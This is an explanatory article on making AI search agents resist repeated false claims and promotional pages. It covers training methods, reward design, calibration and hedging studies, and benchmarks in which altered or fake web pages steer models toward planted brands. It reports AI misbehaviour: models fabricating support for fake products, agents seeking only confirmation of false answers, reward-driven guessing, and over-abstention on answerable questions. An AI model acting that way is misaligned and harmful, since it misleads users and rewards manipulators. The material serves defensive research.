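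Searching more is only a partial remedy. Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1, an open search agent trained with reinforcement learning, to search at least three times. It found the primary evidence about twice as often, but eight echoes still overturned 55.5% of its correct answers, down from 69.1%. Sometimes it used the extra searches only to look for support for the false answer. On a question about who wrote a song, the echoes named Tim Hanseroth instead of his twin brother Phil, who wrote it. Search-R1 searched for Tim's name, found that he was a songwriter for the same singer, and treated this as confirmation. An assistant that checks the battery claim by searching for "home battery 40% savings" risks the same mistake.

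The usual training reward encourages these habits. Under an exact-match reward, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It gets no extra reward for checking. Abstaining, or declining to answer, also scores 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, abstention on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

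### Five changes to the library

EchoSpec, the team's training method, changes the library the agent searches and specifies how each change should affect the answer. The table shows the five changes applied to a battery for which an independent test found a 10% saving.

| Change | What the agent can find | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The test report and paraphrases of it | 10% |
| Inject | The test report and up to eight pages claiming 40% | 10% |
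| Consistent | The test report and up to eight pages claiming 10% | 10% |
| Rewrite | A test report edited to say 40% | 40% |
| Delete | No test report | Abstain |

Each change blocked a shortcut. An agent that always rejected repeated claims would fail when the repeated claim was true, and one that relied on its memory would fail when the researchers rewrote the evidence. The true and false echoes used the same text with only the answer swapped, so writing style was little help in distinguishing them, though a simple classifier could still do so slightly better than chance.

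### Showing the agent how to search

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes shows, and the untrained models rarely searched beyond the pages that repeated the same claim. EchoSpec therefore begins with a warm-start, a round of fine-tuning on successful searches.

To produce these examples, Yang and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion parameters a hint listing the chain of articles that led to the answer. It tried each combination of question and library four times. The team kept an attempt only if it passed three checks:

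- It found the primary evidence and gave the right answer, or searched at least three times before abstaining when the evidence was missing.
- It searched for an article named in the hint only after that title had appeared in the question or in an earlier result.
- It never mentioned the hint.

The checks left examples for 3,582 of 9,892 combinations. The team then deleted the hints and fine-tuned the smaller model on the searches. Without hints, the large model itself accepted the copied claim 63% of the time when there were eight echoes, so the smaller model was learning from searches that had succeeded with the help of hints.

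### A reward that prices wrong answers

Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each attempt:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary evidence found | 1 |
| Right answer, primary evidence not found | α |
| Abstaining when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstaining when the evidence exists | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

Here λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, not the benevolence weight λ in the model of vigilance. When α is below 1, an answer that repeats a copied claim and happens to be right is worth less than a checked answer.

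Suppose the agent has found the primary evidence and its answer has a probability p of being right. Answering has an expected reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p(1 + λ) − λ is above 0, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when λ = 1, or more than 75% likely when λ = 3. When λ = 0, as in the exact-match reward, guessing is always better than abstaining.

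If the agent has not found the primary evidence, a right answer earns only α and the threshold rises to λ / (α + λ). The researchers set α to 0.25, which gives these values:

| Penalty λ | Threshold with primary evidence | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 92% |

The last column assumes that the evidence exists. The agent cannot be sure of that, and abstaining earns a full point if the evidence is missing, so the threshold should be even higher.

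Yang and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1, a penalty so mild that answering is worthwhile with a 9% chance of being right. Someone deciding whether to spend $8,000 on a battery would want a stricter assistant. In simpler training runs, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention from 31.3% to 44.9% when the evidence had been deleted, but reduced accuracy on the unchanged library from 24.7% to 20.9%. The team did not report training with penalties as high as 1 or 3.

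The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the primary evidence and the articles that lead to it. The bonus depends only on which pages the agent finds, not on whether it then answers or abstains, so it does not change the threshold for answering.

The standard version of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a question and learns from how each reward compares with the group's average. The standard version divides that difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in six attempts at an answerable question, the agent abstains twice and answers wrongly four times. The average reward is −2λ/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47λ, so each abstention scores +1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71, whatever the value of λ. When trained with this version, the agent soon abstained on 61%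 to 79% of answerable questions. EchoSpec subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### What the training achieved

The full training took about two hours on four high-end chips. The table compares three versions of the same Qwen model. The last row covers seven ordinary question sets with nothing added to the library.

| Measure | Untrained | Exact-match reward | EchoSpec |
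|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by one echo | 41.9% | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers overturned by eight echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Primary evidence found despite eight echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Right answers despite eight echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
| Share of attempted answers that were right | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

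EchoSpec halved the damage from eight echoes, and the gains were similar for a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model. The gains also held with search tools that the agent had not used in training.

Still, the trained agent missed the primary evidence in about three-quarters of the eight-echo cases and answered only one question in six correctly. The questions were hard even without echoes, when it answered 27% correctly. It also didn't abstain much more often when the evidence was missing (37.6% of questions) than when it was present (27.8%). The Llama version did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

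The warm-start mattered more than the reward. An agent with only the warm-start gave way to eight echoes 47.2% of the time. An agent with the new reward but no warm-start did so 69.4% of the time, more often than an agent with no training. Setting λ to 0 in the full method hardly changed how often the agent gave way, but cut abstention on missing evidence to 20.6%. The demonstrations apparently taught the agent to keep searching, and the penalty mainly taught it when to decline.

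Familiar wording also helped the agent resist false claims. The training echoes came from one language model. On test questions with echoes from the same model, false claims overturned 19.0% of correct answers, compared with 38.8% on other questions with echoes from a different model. Most of the difference arose when the agent missed the primary evidence and had to judge the echoes without it, as it often would with a new battery.

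TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters, allowed fewer false answers than EchoSpec (22.8% of correct answers overturned). But the untrained model using it answered only 9.4% of the eight-echo questions correctly, because removing the echoes does not retrieve the missing page. The two methods together did better than either alone, with 12.8% overturned and 19.0% correct.

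### Rewarding independent support in the answer

Zhao and colleagues reward how an agent uses the pages it already has, without changing how it searches. Their reward model, a small model that scores answers during training, applies six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The label is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

| Check | Example of an answer that fails | Label | Reward |
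|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | States the 40% saving without a source | 1 | 0 |
| Several sources | Cites only the maker's page | 2 | 0.17 |
| Independent sources | Cites the maker, a reseller and a blog that copied it | 3 | 0.33 |
| Conflict noticed | Cites two tests that found 40% and ignores one that found 10% | 4 | 0.50 |
| Evidence combined fairly | Mentions a disagreement but not who found what | 5 | 0.67 |
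| Conflict weighed | Names both sides but prefers the older, weaker test | 6 | 0.83 |
| None failed | Explains the disagreement and favours the better test | 7 | 1 |

For the third check, the model traces each citation to its evidence root, which is where the support for the claim originated. Counting separate websites would be almost useless because nearly every answer would pass.

The reward model, with only 4 billion parameters, is small enough to score every attempt during training. It gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before its own training. Zhao and colleagues had to construct most of the training examples because real answers seldom reached the later checks.

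They then used the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed sets of retrieved pages. A separate, stronger model labeled the answers to 512 questions. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, but only 9.8% passed every check.

On this scale, an answer to a product question that cites one good independent test fails the second check and scores 0.17, while an answer that cites three copies of the maker's claim passes that check and scores 0.33. A developer training a shopping assistant would need to change this, or the assistant could learn to add copies of the same claim to its answers. The reward also measures how well an answer uses its pages, not whether it is true, so an answer that cites two independent sources can receive full marks even if both are wrong. Zhao and colleagues say that the reward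 should accompany a correctness check. Their data were mostly Chinese and came from one service.

EchoSpec trains an agent to find evidence, while this reward trains it to describe that evidence honestly, so a developer could in principle use both.

### From false facts to sales claims

These experiments used false factual claims, such as a wrong date or a fabricated news event, not marketing copy. SearchGEO comes closer to marketing copy because it tests product advice. In EchoSpec, a primary passage always settles the question unless the researchers have deleted it, and the agent learns to accept whatever that passage contains.

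A sales claim may have no such passage. If the assistant traces the 40% figure back through the blogs and the reseller, it reaches the maker's press release. Tracing the $90 billion figure would likewise lead only to a forecast. The press release is the original source, but the maker has an interest in the claim, and an agent that had learned to trust originals might repeat the 40% figure with more confidence than before. A developer would therefore have to combine this training with the matched pairs.

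The correct response to missing evidence would also change from abstaining to attributing the claim to the maker. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test for research agents, already has similar rules. An agent may assert what it has verified, but it must attribute a first-hand report to its source and hedge a report that has passed through others.

A developer could build this into EchoSpec's reward by paying, say, half a point for an accurate attribution. Stating the figure as fact would then be worthwhile only if

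p > (λ + 0.5) / (1 + λ)

which is 75% for λ = 1 and 87.5% for λ = 3. After the trade magazine's small trial and any number of blogs repeating it, the homeowner's probability is still 0.63, so the assistant should attribute the 40% to the magazine. But if attribution always paid half a point, the agent might stop at the first page it could quote, so the developer would have to pay less for it whenever the library contained an independent test.

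## Setting the answer's confidence and putting it into words

After a search agent traces the 40% saving back to the maker's press release, it still has to decide how confident to sound to the homeowner. It first estimates the probability that the claim is true, such as the 0.32 from the earlier odds calculation, and then puts that probability into words. Either step can fail on its own. The agent can arrive at 0.32 and still write "cuts bills by 40%", or it can attach "may" to every claim on the page, including the price.

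### Scoring a stated probability

To train or test the first step, developers need scores that reward accurate probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better.

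If claims like the maker's prove true 32% of the time, an assistant that states 0.90 has an expected score of

0.32 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.68 × (0.90 − 0)² ≈ 0.55

Stating 0.32 gives an expected score of about 0.22, and no other number does better. If a share q of the claims is true and the stated probability is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is uncertainty that only more evidence can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating a probability other than q. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if an honest probability earns the best expected score.

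Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The third measure, AUROC, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order:

AUROC = P(confidence in a correct answer > confidence in an incorrect one)

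with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve.

The table compares three invented assistants judging 100 claims, 32 of which are true. The third gives 40 claims a confidence of 0.65, and 26 of them are true. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 0.10, and six of them are true.

| Stated probability | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
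| 0.90 for every claim | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 for every claim | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 or 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

The second assistant has a perfect ECE but cannot help anyone choose between two batteries. A developer who reported only ECE would miss the difference between the second and third assistants.

### More pages and false certainty

Reading more pages should not make a model more confident unless those pages contain evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that models often become more confident anyway. They tested four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from four datasets. The models were given three Wikipedia passages along with the questions and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search tool. They cite earlier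 work in which anything above 0.25 counts as unsatisfactory.

In a controlled version, two of the models received a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Unhelpful passages that supported a wrong answer did the most damage, because the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question raised the average stated confidence, as did passages on unrelated topics. Similarly, two articles about home batteries that never mention savings could make an assistant more confident in the 40% figure.

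Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for how a model should respond:

- If the passages contradict one another, answer from the model's own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, give the same answer and confidence as if they were absent.
- If no passage helps, again answer from the model's own knowledge.

The researchers then had each model produce its own training examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote misleading and irrelevant passages for questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The model being trained judged the passages individually and as a set, then gave an answer and a confidence, making several attempts at each question. The researchers discarded attempts that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining attempt with the best Brier score, which favours high confidence in right answers and low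 confidence in wrong ones. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

The table averages the results over the four models and four datasets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Untrained, rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Training on the confidence numbers alone did not improve calibration on average, and it made calibration worse for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the improvement seems to come from the written judgments of the passages. This fits the earlier suggestion that target answers about the battery should give the reason for the doubt.

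Even so, an ECE of 0.30 is still poor by the researchers' own standard, and the tests covered only small models, short answers and mostly artificial noise. The first rule also works badly for sales pages. It assumes that a model cannot tell which of two conflicting passages is right, so an independent test showing a 10% saving would stop influencing the answer if the maker's page contradicted it. The rule would at least produce low confidence about a new battery, but the homeowner would lose the one useful piece of evidence.

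### Adjusting for how often pages are right

Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule for such conflicts can work everywhere. A rule such as "trust the page" earns one average score when pages are right and another when they are wrong, so its overall score varies linearly between the two with the share of pages that are right. A system that knows this share can switch strategy accordingly, so its best possible score is never below that of any fixed rule.

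They tested this with questions whose supporting facts they could alter without changing the question. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong.

Their own system takes the expected share of right pages as a setting, π, and adjusts each page-based answer for it:

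new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share in the system's training data. For example, an assistant trained on pages that were right 75% of the time might give the 40% saving a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4. If sellers' savings claims hold up only 32% of the time, the new odds are 4 × 0.47 / 3 ≈ 0.63, a probability of 0.39. A developer could keep one setting for savings claims and another for prices, which would carry the discount into the number without retraining the model.

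The formula is exact only if each kind of page, right or wrong, looks the same in both settings. How common each kind is can differ. That is a strong assumption, because some sellers' false pages are more carefully written than honest pages. In an outside test, the system gave answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% of them were right. Changing π still moved the results in the right direction, but the probabilities were unreliable.

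Using Qwen, the system scored 45 on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 29 for the best earlier method. But its gains depend on the model knowing something about the subject. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the system scored 2 and an ordinary reader of the same documents scored 11.

### Rewards that punish confident errors

Reinforcement learning can build the Brier score into the reward. In *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns

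reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.90 earns about −1.41, and one given with confidence 0.30 earns about −1.05. A right answer earns more when the confidence is high.

EchoSpec's threshold for abstaining depended on a fixed penalty. CalibraRL instead sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question, from how the model's other attempts at it turned out:

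reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

where q is the estimated probability that the model gets this question right less than half the time when it answers. Suppose the model answers a question six times and is right once. Starting with no opinion about its accuracy, Bayes' rule gives q ≈ 0.94, so abstaining earns about +0.44. If it is right five times out of six, q is about 0.06 and abstaining earns −0.44. The model learns to decline the questions it usually gets wrong, and nobody has to label them in advance.

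Zhang and colleagues trained one Llama and one Qwen model on three question sets, with five Wikipedia passages per question. Average ECE fell 30.8%, from 0.35 in the untrained models to 0.24 after training. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confidence term. Removing the term lowered accuracy on attempted questions by only about one percentage point.

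The price was fewer answers. These figures, for the Llama model on one question set, follow from the reported scores.

| Reward scheme | Questions answered | Right, out of all | Wrong, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | Nearly 100% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 53% | 34% | 19% |
| CalibraRL | 39% | 27% | 12% |

CalibraRL gave about seven fewer right answers and seven fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the fixed rewards in the middle row. That would probably suit someone about to spend $8,000 on a battery, but it might not suit someone with little to lose from a wrong answer. The Qwen model's results improved overall, with its average margin of right over wrong answers rising from 15 points to 21.

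The homeowner never sees the confidence this method trains, which is the average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. The reward also depends on checking the model's answer against a reference answer. If the developer took the reference for the battery's saving from the maker's page, training would make the assistant more confident in the 40% figure.

### Training on forecasts that have come due

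When a model forecasts an event, the outcome later serves as the reference answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability, which the researchers scored against what happened 7 to 90 days later.

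The prompt told the model to accept established facts in the articles but to treat predictions, projections and expert opinions as "evidence to weigh, not ground truth". An assistant reading sales pages needs to make the same distinction. The prompt also told the model to admit when the articles were insufficient and to widen its uncertainty.

The researchers compared five proper scoring rules as rewards, including the Brier score and a logarithmic score. For a stated probability p, the logarithmic score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, raising the stated probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Training on the logarithmic score therefore gives a forecaster a strong reason to avoid saying that something "will" happen.

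| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta, weighted towards 0.50 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting 0.285 every time would give a Brier score of about 0.204. Three of the rewards cut ECE by more than half, and the Brier reward cut it by 48%. The logarithmic reward also produced the forecasts that varied least between attempts, which matters to a homeowner who will ask only once. Turtel and colleagues caution that most of the comparison uses only one training run per reward, so the small differences between rewards may be due to chance.

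Every version of the model, including the untrained one, received the same prompt, so the experiment shows that training on outcomes helps, but not whether the prompt's sentence about projections also helps. Like EchoSpec, the experiment left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would distort the incentives of a proper score.

A developer cannot score the $90 billion forecast until 2030, but could train on old market forecasts whose target years have passed, provided the outcomes were not already in the model's training data. Results from 90-day questions about politics and sport may not apply to five-year questions about markets.

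Models may need an instruction to weigh projections, judging by how they behave without one. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without any news and then with up to ten news snippets. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, one model correctly answered no with confidence 0.85. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to that level, it answered yes with confidence 0.65. They call this error rumour overweighting.

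The headlines included the word "likely", so keeping an author's hedge does not guarantee that the model will act on it. The researchers describe such cases but do not count them. Averaged over the four models, news raised accuracy on finance questions from 47% to 59% but lowered it on technology questions from 68% to 58%. These averages are rough because each category had only 25 questions. GPT-5 was the only one of the four models whose overall accuracy improved with news.

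### What a model's "probably" is worth

Once an assistant has a probability, it can state the number or use an epistemic marker, a word or phrase that signals certainty or doubt. By default, models choose these markers badly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in a version with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged little more often when they guessed a missing detail wrong than when they got a clear question wrong.

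A hedge could still be useful if each model used it consistently. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 70% of the time on every topic, readers or software could learn to treat the phrase as 70%. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven datasets. They measured each model's accuracy when it used each marker, then checked whether that figure predicted its accuracy on new questions. On questions from the same dataset, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.2%, about half the 16.6% for confidence stated as numbers. On questions from other datasets it rose to 17.7%, which eliminated the advantage.

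The ranking of confidence words by accuracy changed between datasets. A model might be right more often after "probably" than after "possibly" on school science, but less often on law. A developer who calibrates an assistant's wording on trivia therefore can't assume that the calibration will hold for product claims.

A model's wording can reflect only the uncertainty the model has, so accuracy may be the wrong standard for judging it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) compared uncertainty markers with the model's own consistency. They asked each question repeatedly and treated a statement as confident if few of the other answers contradicted it. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the confidence behind each marker was fairly stable within a task and less stable between tasks. Confidence also differed very little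 from one marker to another. Much of the apparent ordering of markers by confidence came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's marker rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

### Training the wording separately

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models for this second step. They aimed for faithful calibration, where a model's expressed confidence matches the consistency of its answers when it is asked repeatedly. In the first stage, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence, and reinforcement learning rewards scores close to that consistency. Smaller rewards protect accuracy and ordinary calibration. In the second stage, another model replaces each score with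 a suitable hedge and smooths the text.

The unusual part is that the model also predicts how many of its own scores are faithful. The training uses

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 90% and the actual share is 60%, Z is 0.91. Among attempts whose scores are more faithful than average, training gives extra weight to those with a high Z.

Average faithfulness over ten datasets, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for a Qwen model of the same size. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.77 and 0.51, respectively. After the rewriting stage, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83, so converting numbers into words lost very little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to hedge faithfully, scored 0.61 and 0.70. The gains carried over well to other subjects, even though training used only 2,000 questions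 from one trivia dataset.

Faithfulness is a dangerous training target for an assistant that reads sales pages. If the maker's page is the only source, the model may repeat the 40% saving in all twenty attempts. Its consistency is then 100%, so a perfectly faithful answer would state it without a hedge, and the training would have preserved the maker's certainty. On the Llama model, factual calibration was also worse with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20.

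Because the two stages are separate, a developer could avoid this problem by taking the probability from a step that discounts the source, such as the adjustment in Pham and Tran's system, and using only the rewriting stage to express it. The rewriting model would then receive 0.32 for the savings sentence and would not need any information about how that number was calculated. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

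### Hedges that disappear in summaries

Many assistants summarize pages before they write an answer, and a summary can drop a limit that the author stated clearly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the scientific texts being summarized. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity ("75% of patients" becomes "patients"), moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

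A summary of a careful battery trial could have all three problems. "In 12 homes with solar panels, bills fell by 40% over one year" would become "The battery cuts household bills by 40%, so homeowners should consider one." The summary has some basis in the original, but it omits the 12 homes, the solar panels and the one-year period, which makes it almost identical to the maker's own claim.

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries written by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The Claude models broadened few conclusions or none, while ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier.

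Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain a broad conclusion. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 65 of the summaries written with a simple prompt and 80 of those written when the prompt said to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models tested, setting randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a common higher setting.

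Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source and did not judge whether the broader conclusion was true, so some changes may have been harmless. Their texts were also scientific papers, which usually state their limits, whereas a sales page may state no limits for a summary to omit. When a page does state them, a developer could have the summarizing model copy the sample, the period and phrases such as "up to" into separate fields before writing the summary. This is more specific than asking for accuracy, but the study did not test it.

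### Three ways to report the $90 billion

The choice of words matters most for a sentence like the maker's market forecast. Suppose the assistant has traced it to a research firm that sells reports to battery companies. It could report the forecast in any of these ways:

1. **Repeated as fact.** "The home-battery market will reach $90 billion by 2030."
2. **Attributed to its source.** "According to a market research firm, the home-battery market will reach $90 billion by 2030."
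3. **Attributed, with the interest and a confidence level.** "A research firm that sells reports to battery companies forecasts a $90 billion market by 2030, and the battery maker quotes it on its sales page. I think the market is unlikely to get that far (about a 3% chance). My estimate is $58 billion, and I'd expect it to land between $35 billion and $80 billion."

The numbers in the third version come from the earlier invented example, which gave an estimate of $58 billion with a standard deviation of $17 billion. A normal distribution with those values puts about 3% of the probability above $90 billion and about 80% between $35 billion and $80 billion. An assistant without a comparable basis for its numbers should not make up a percentage. It could write that it has found nothing to support the figure and that such forecasts often miss by a wide margin.

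The second version is accurate, and it would pass a test that checks only whether the cited page supports the sentence. But the homeowner could still believe the $90 billion forecast after reading it. "A market research firm" sounds like a neutral expert, and the sentence omits who buys the firm's reports. The sentence also keeps the word "will." And an assistant would use the same wording for a forecast it considered 90% likely, so the homeowner can't tell from "according to" how much to believe this one.

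Readers may not take attribution as much of a warning. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sample sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. A sentence beginning "The general consensus is that" averaged 70, and an unhedged statement averaged 78. This is only a hint, because these are single sentences about different facts and a vague consensus is not the same as a named seller. But linguists often class reporting verbs such as "claims" as hedges, and a developer who did the same might credit the second version with caution that readers don't notice.

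The same ratings suggest giving a number along with the word. Five readers gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been" scores ranging from 45 to 65. For the savings claim, "I'd put the chance at about one in three" leaves less room for such disagreement than "possibly".

Pham and Tran recall the AI search answers of May 2024 that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. The answers accurately repeated a joke from a forum thread. Adding "according to a forum user" would have made them more honest, but a cook would still have needed to know that the advice was a joke. Pham and Tran's own system has the model state the page's claim, the model's own knowledge and how the two relate, then commit to an answer only if its probability exceeds one half. For the $90 billion forecast, the model would similarly compare the forecast with past growth and choose between them.

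### What it costs to hedge everything

An assistant that qualifies every sentence to guard against promotional claims may also cast doubt on claims that are usually right. Suppose half the claims on battery pages are prices and specifications, which are right 95% of the time, and half are savings claims, which are right 32% of the time.

| Confidence stated | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 for everything | 0.30 |
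| 0.50 for everything | 0.25 |
| 0.95 for prices, 0.32 for savings | 0.13 |

Hedging every claim works better than believing every claim, which may be why it looks like progress in testing. But it captures less than a third of the available improvement, and the homeowner can no longer tell the $8,000 price, which the seller will honour, from the 40% saving, which nobody has checked. A model that stated the overall average of about 0.64 for every claim would have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), with a Brier score of 0.23.

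A prompt meant to improve hedging can make a model's choice of hedge less informative about its confidence. When Liu and Cohan used a prompt that earlier research had found to make hedging more faithful, the confidence behind different markers became more alike in all four models they tested. For Llama 3.1, their measure of the spread between markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

Readers can also learn to ignore hedges that appear on every line. An assistant that writes "The battery may cost around $8,000 and may cut bills by 40%" hedges a checkout price in the same way as an untested claim. A slightly longer version expresses doubt only about the savings, where the evidence is weak: "The battery costs $8,000. The maker says it cuts bills by 40%, but I found no independent test and think a saving that large is unlikely."

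## Tests of product advice drawn from promotional and fake pages

Several recent tests score an assistant's product recommendations, because an assistant can hedge every claim correctly and still recommend the wrong product. Researchers show a model promotional or fake pages, ask it what to buy, and count how often it picks the planted product. Two of the most detailed tests, FORGE and SearchGEO, rank the same models in nearly opposite orders, so a developer who reads only one of them could choose the wrong model.

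### Real pages with one brand swapped

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built the FORGE benchmark to study the trick behind the invented Apollo-9 wristband without adding more fake pages to the public web. They chose 225 products in 15 categories, from screen protectors to barbecue restaurants, ran a live Chinese-language search for each, and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and left the web address, the order and the rest of the text unchanged. Twelve models then read the ten pages and recommended five options.

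Luo and Chen counted a model as fooled if its answer named the invented brand. This measure would also count an answer that named the brand to warn against it, but 99% of the 1,154 answers that named one put it in the list of recommendations. When the models read the original pages, none of 275 answers named an invented brand.

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake least often, in 13.3% of cases, and Ministral 3, a small open model, most often, in 73.8%. The average was 42.7%. When a fake made the list, it ranked first 57% of the time. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake in 40.4% of cases, about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

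### When a fake succeeds

Luo and Chen tested six open models on 45 electronics and appliance products and found that the first search result mattered far more than the others. When one altered page was the top result, the fake appeared in 2% to 27% of answers, depending on the model. When that page was in any lower position, the fake appeared in only 1% to 4% of answers on average. With three altered pages, it appeared in 16% to 64% of answers, and with ten, in 44% to 100%.

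In more than half of the searches, the top result was on a forum, blog or similar site where anyone with an account can post.

Some categories were much easier to exploit. The fake appeared in 82% of restaurant recommendations and 60% of those for supplements, but in only 30% for home appliances and 23% for phones and computers. To find out why, Luo and Chen asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages. Fakes succeeded less often in categories where the models' own lists agreed more (a correlation of −0.65). The models presumably have more reliable information about big phone makers than about restaurants in Shenzhen. Agreement is only an indirect measure of knowledge, and 15 categories is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a newly released battery would be easy to fake.

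Some models also made up support for the fake product. Claude Opus 4.7 described an invented screen protector as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese tech forum), though none of the altered pages contained that claim. Phrases suggesting popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the fake product as in those that didn't. An assistant could similarly add "popular with homeowners" to the battery maker's 40% figure, a promotional claim the maker never made.

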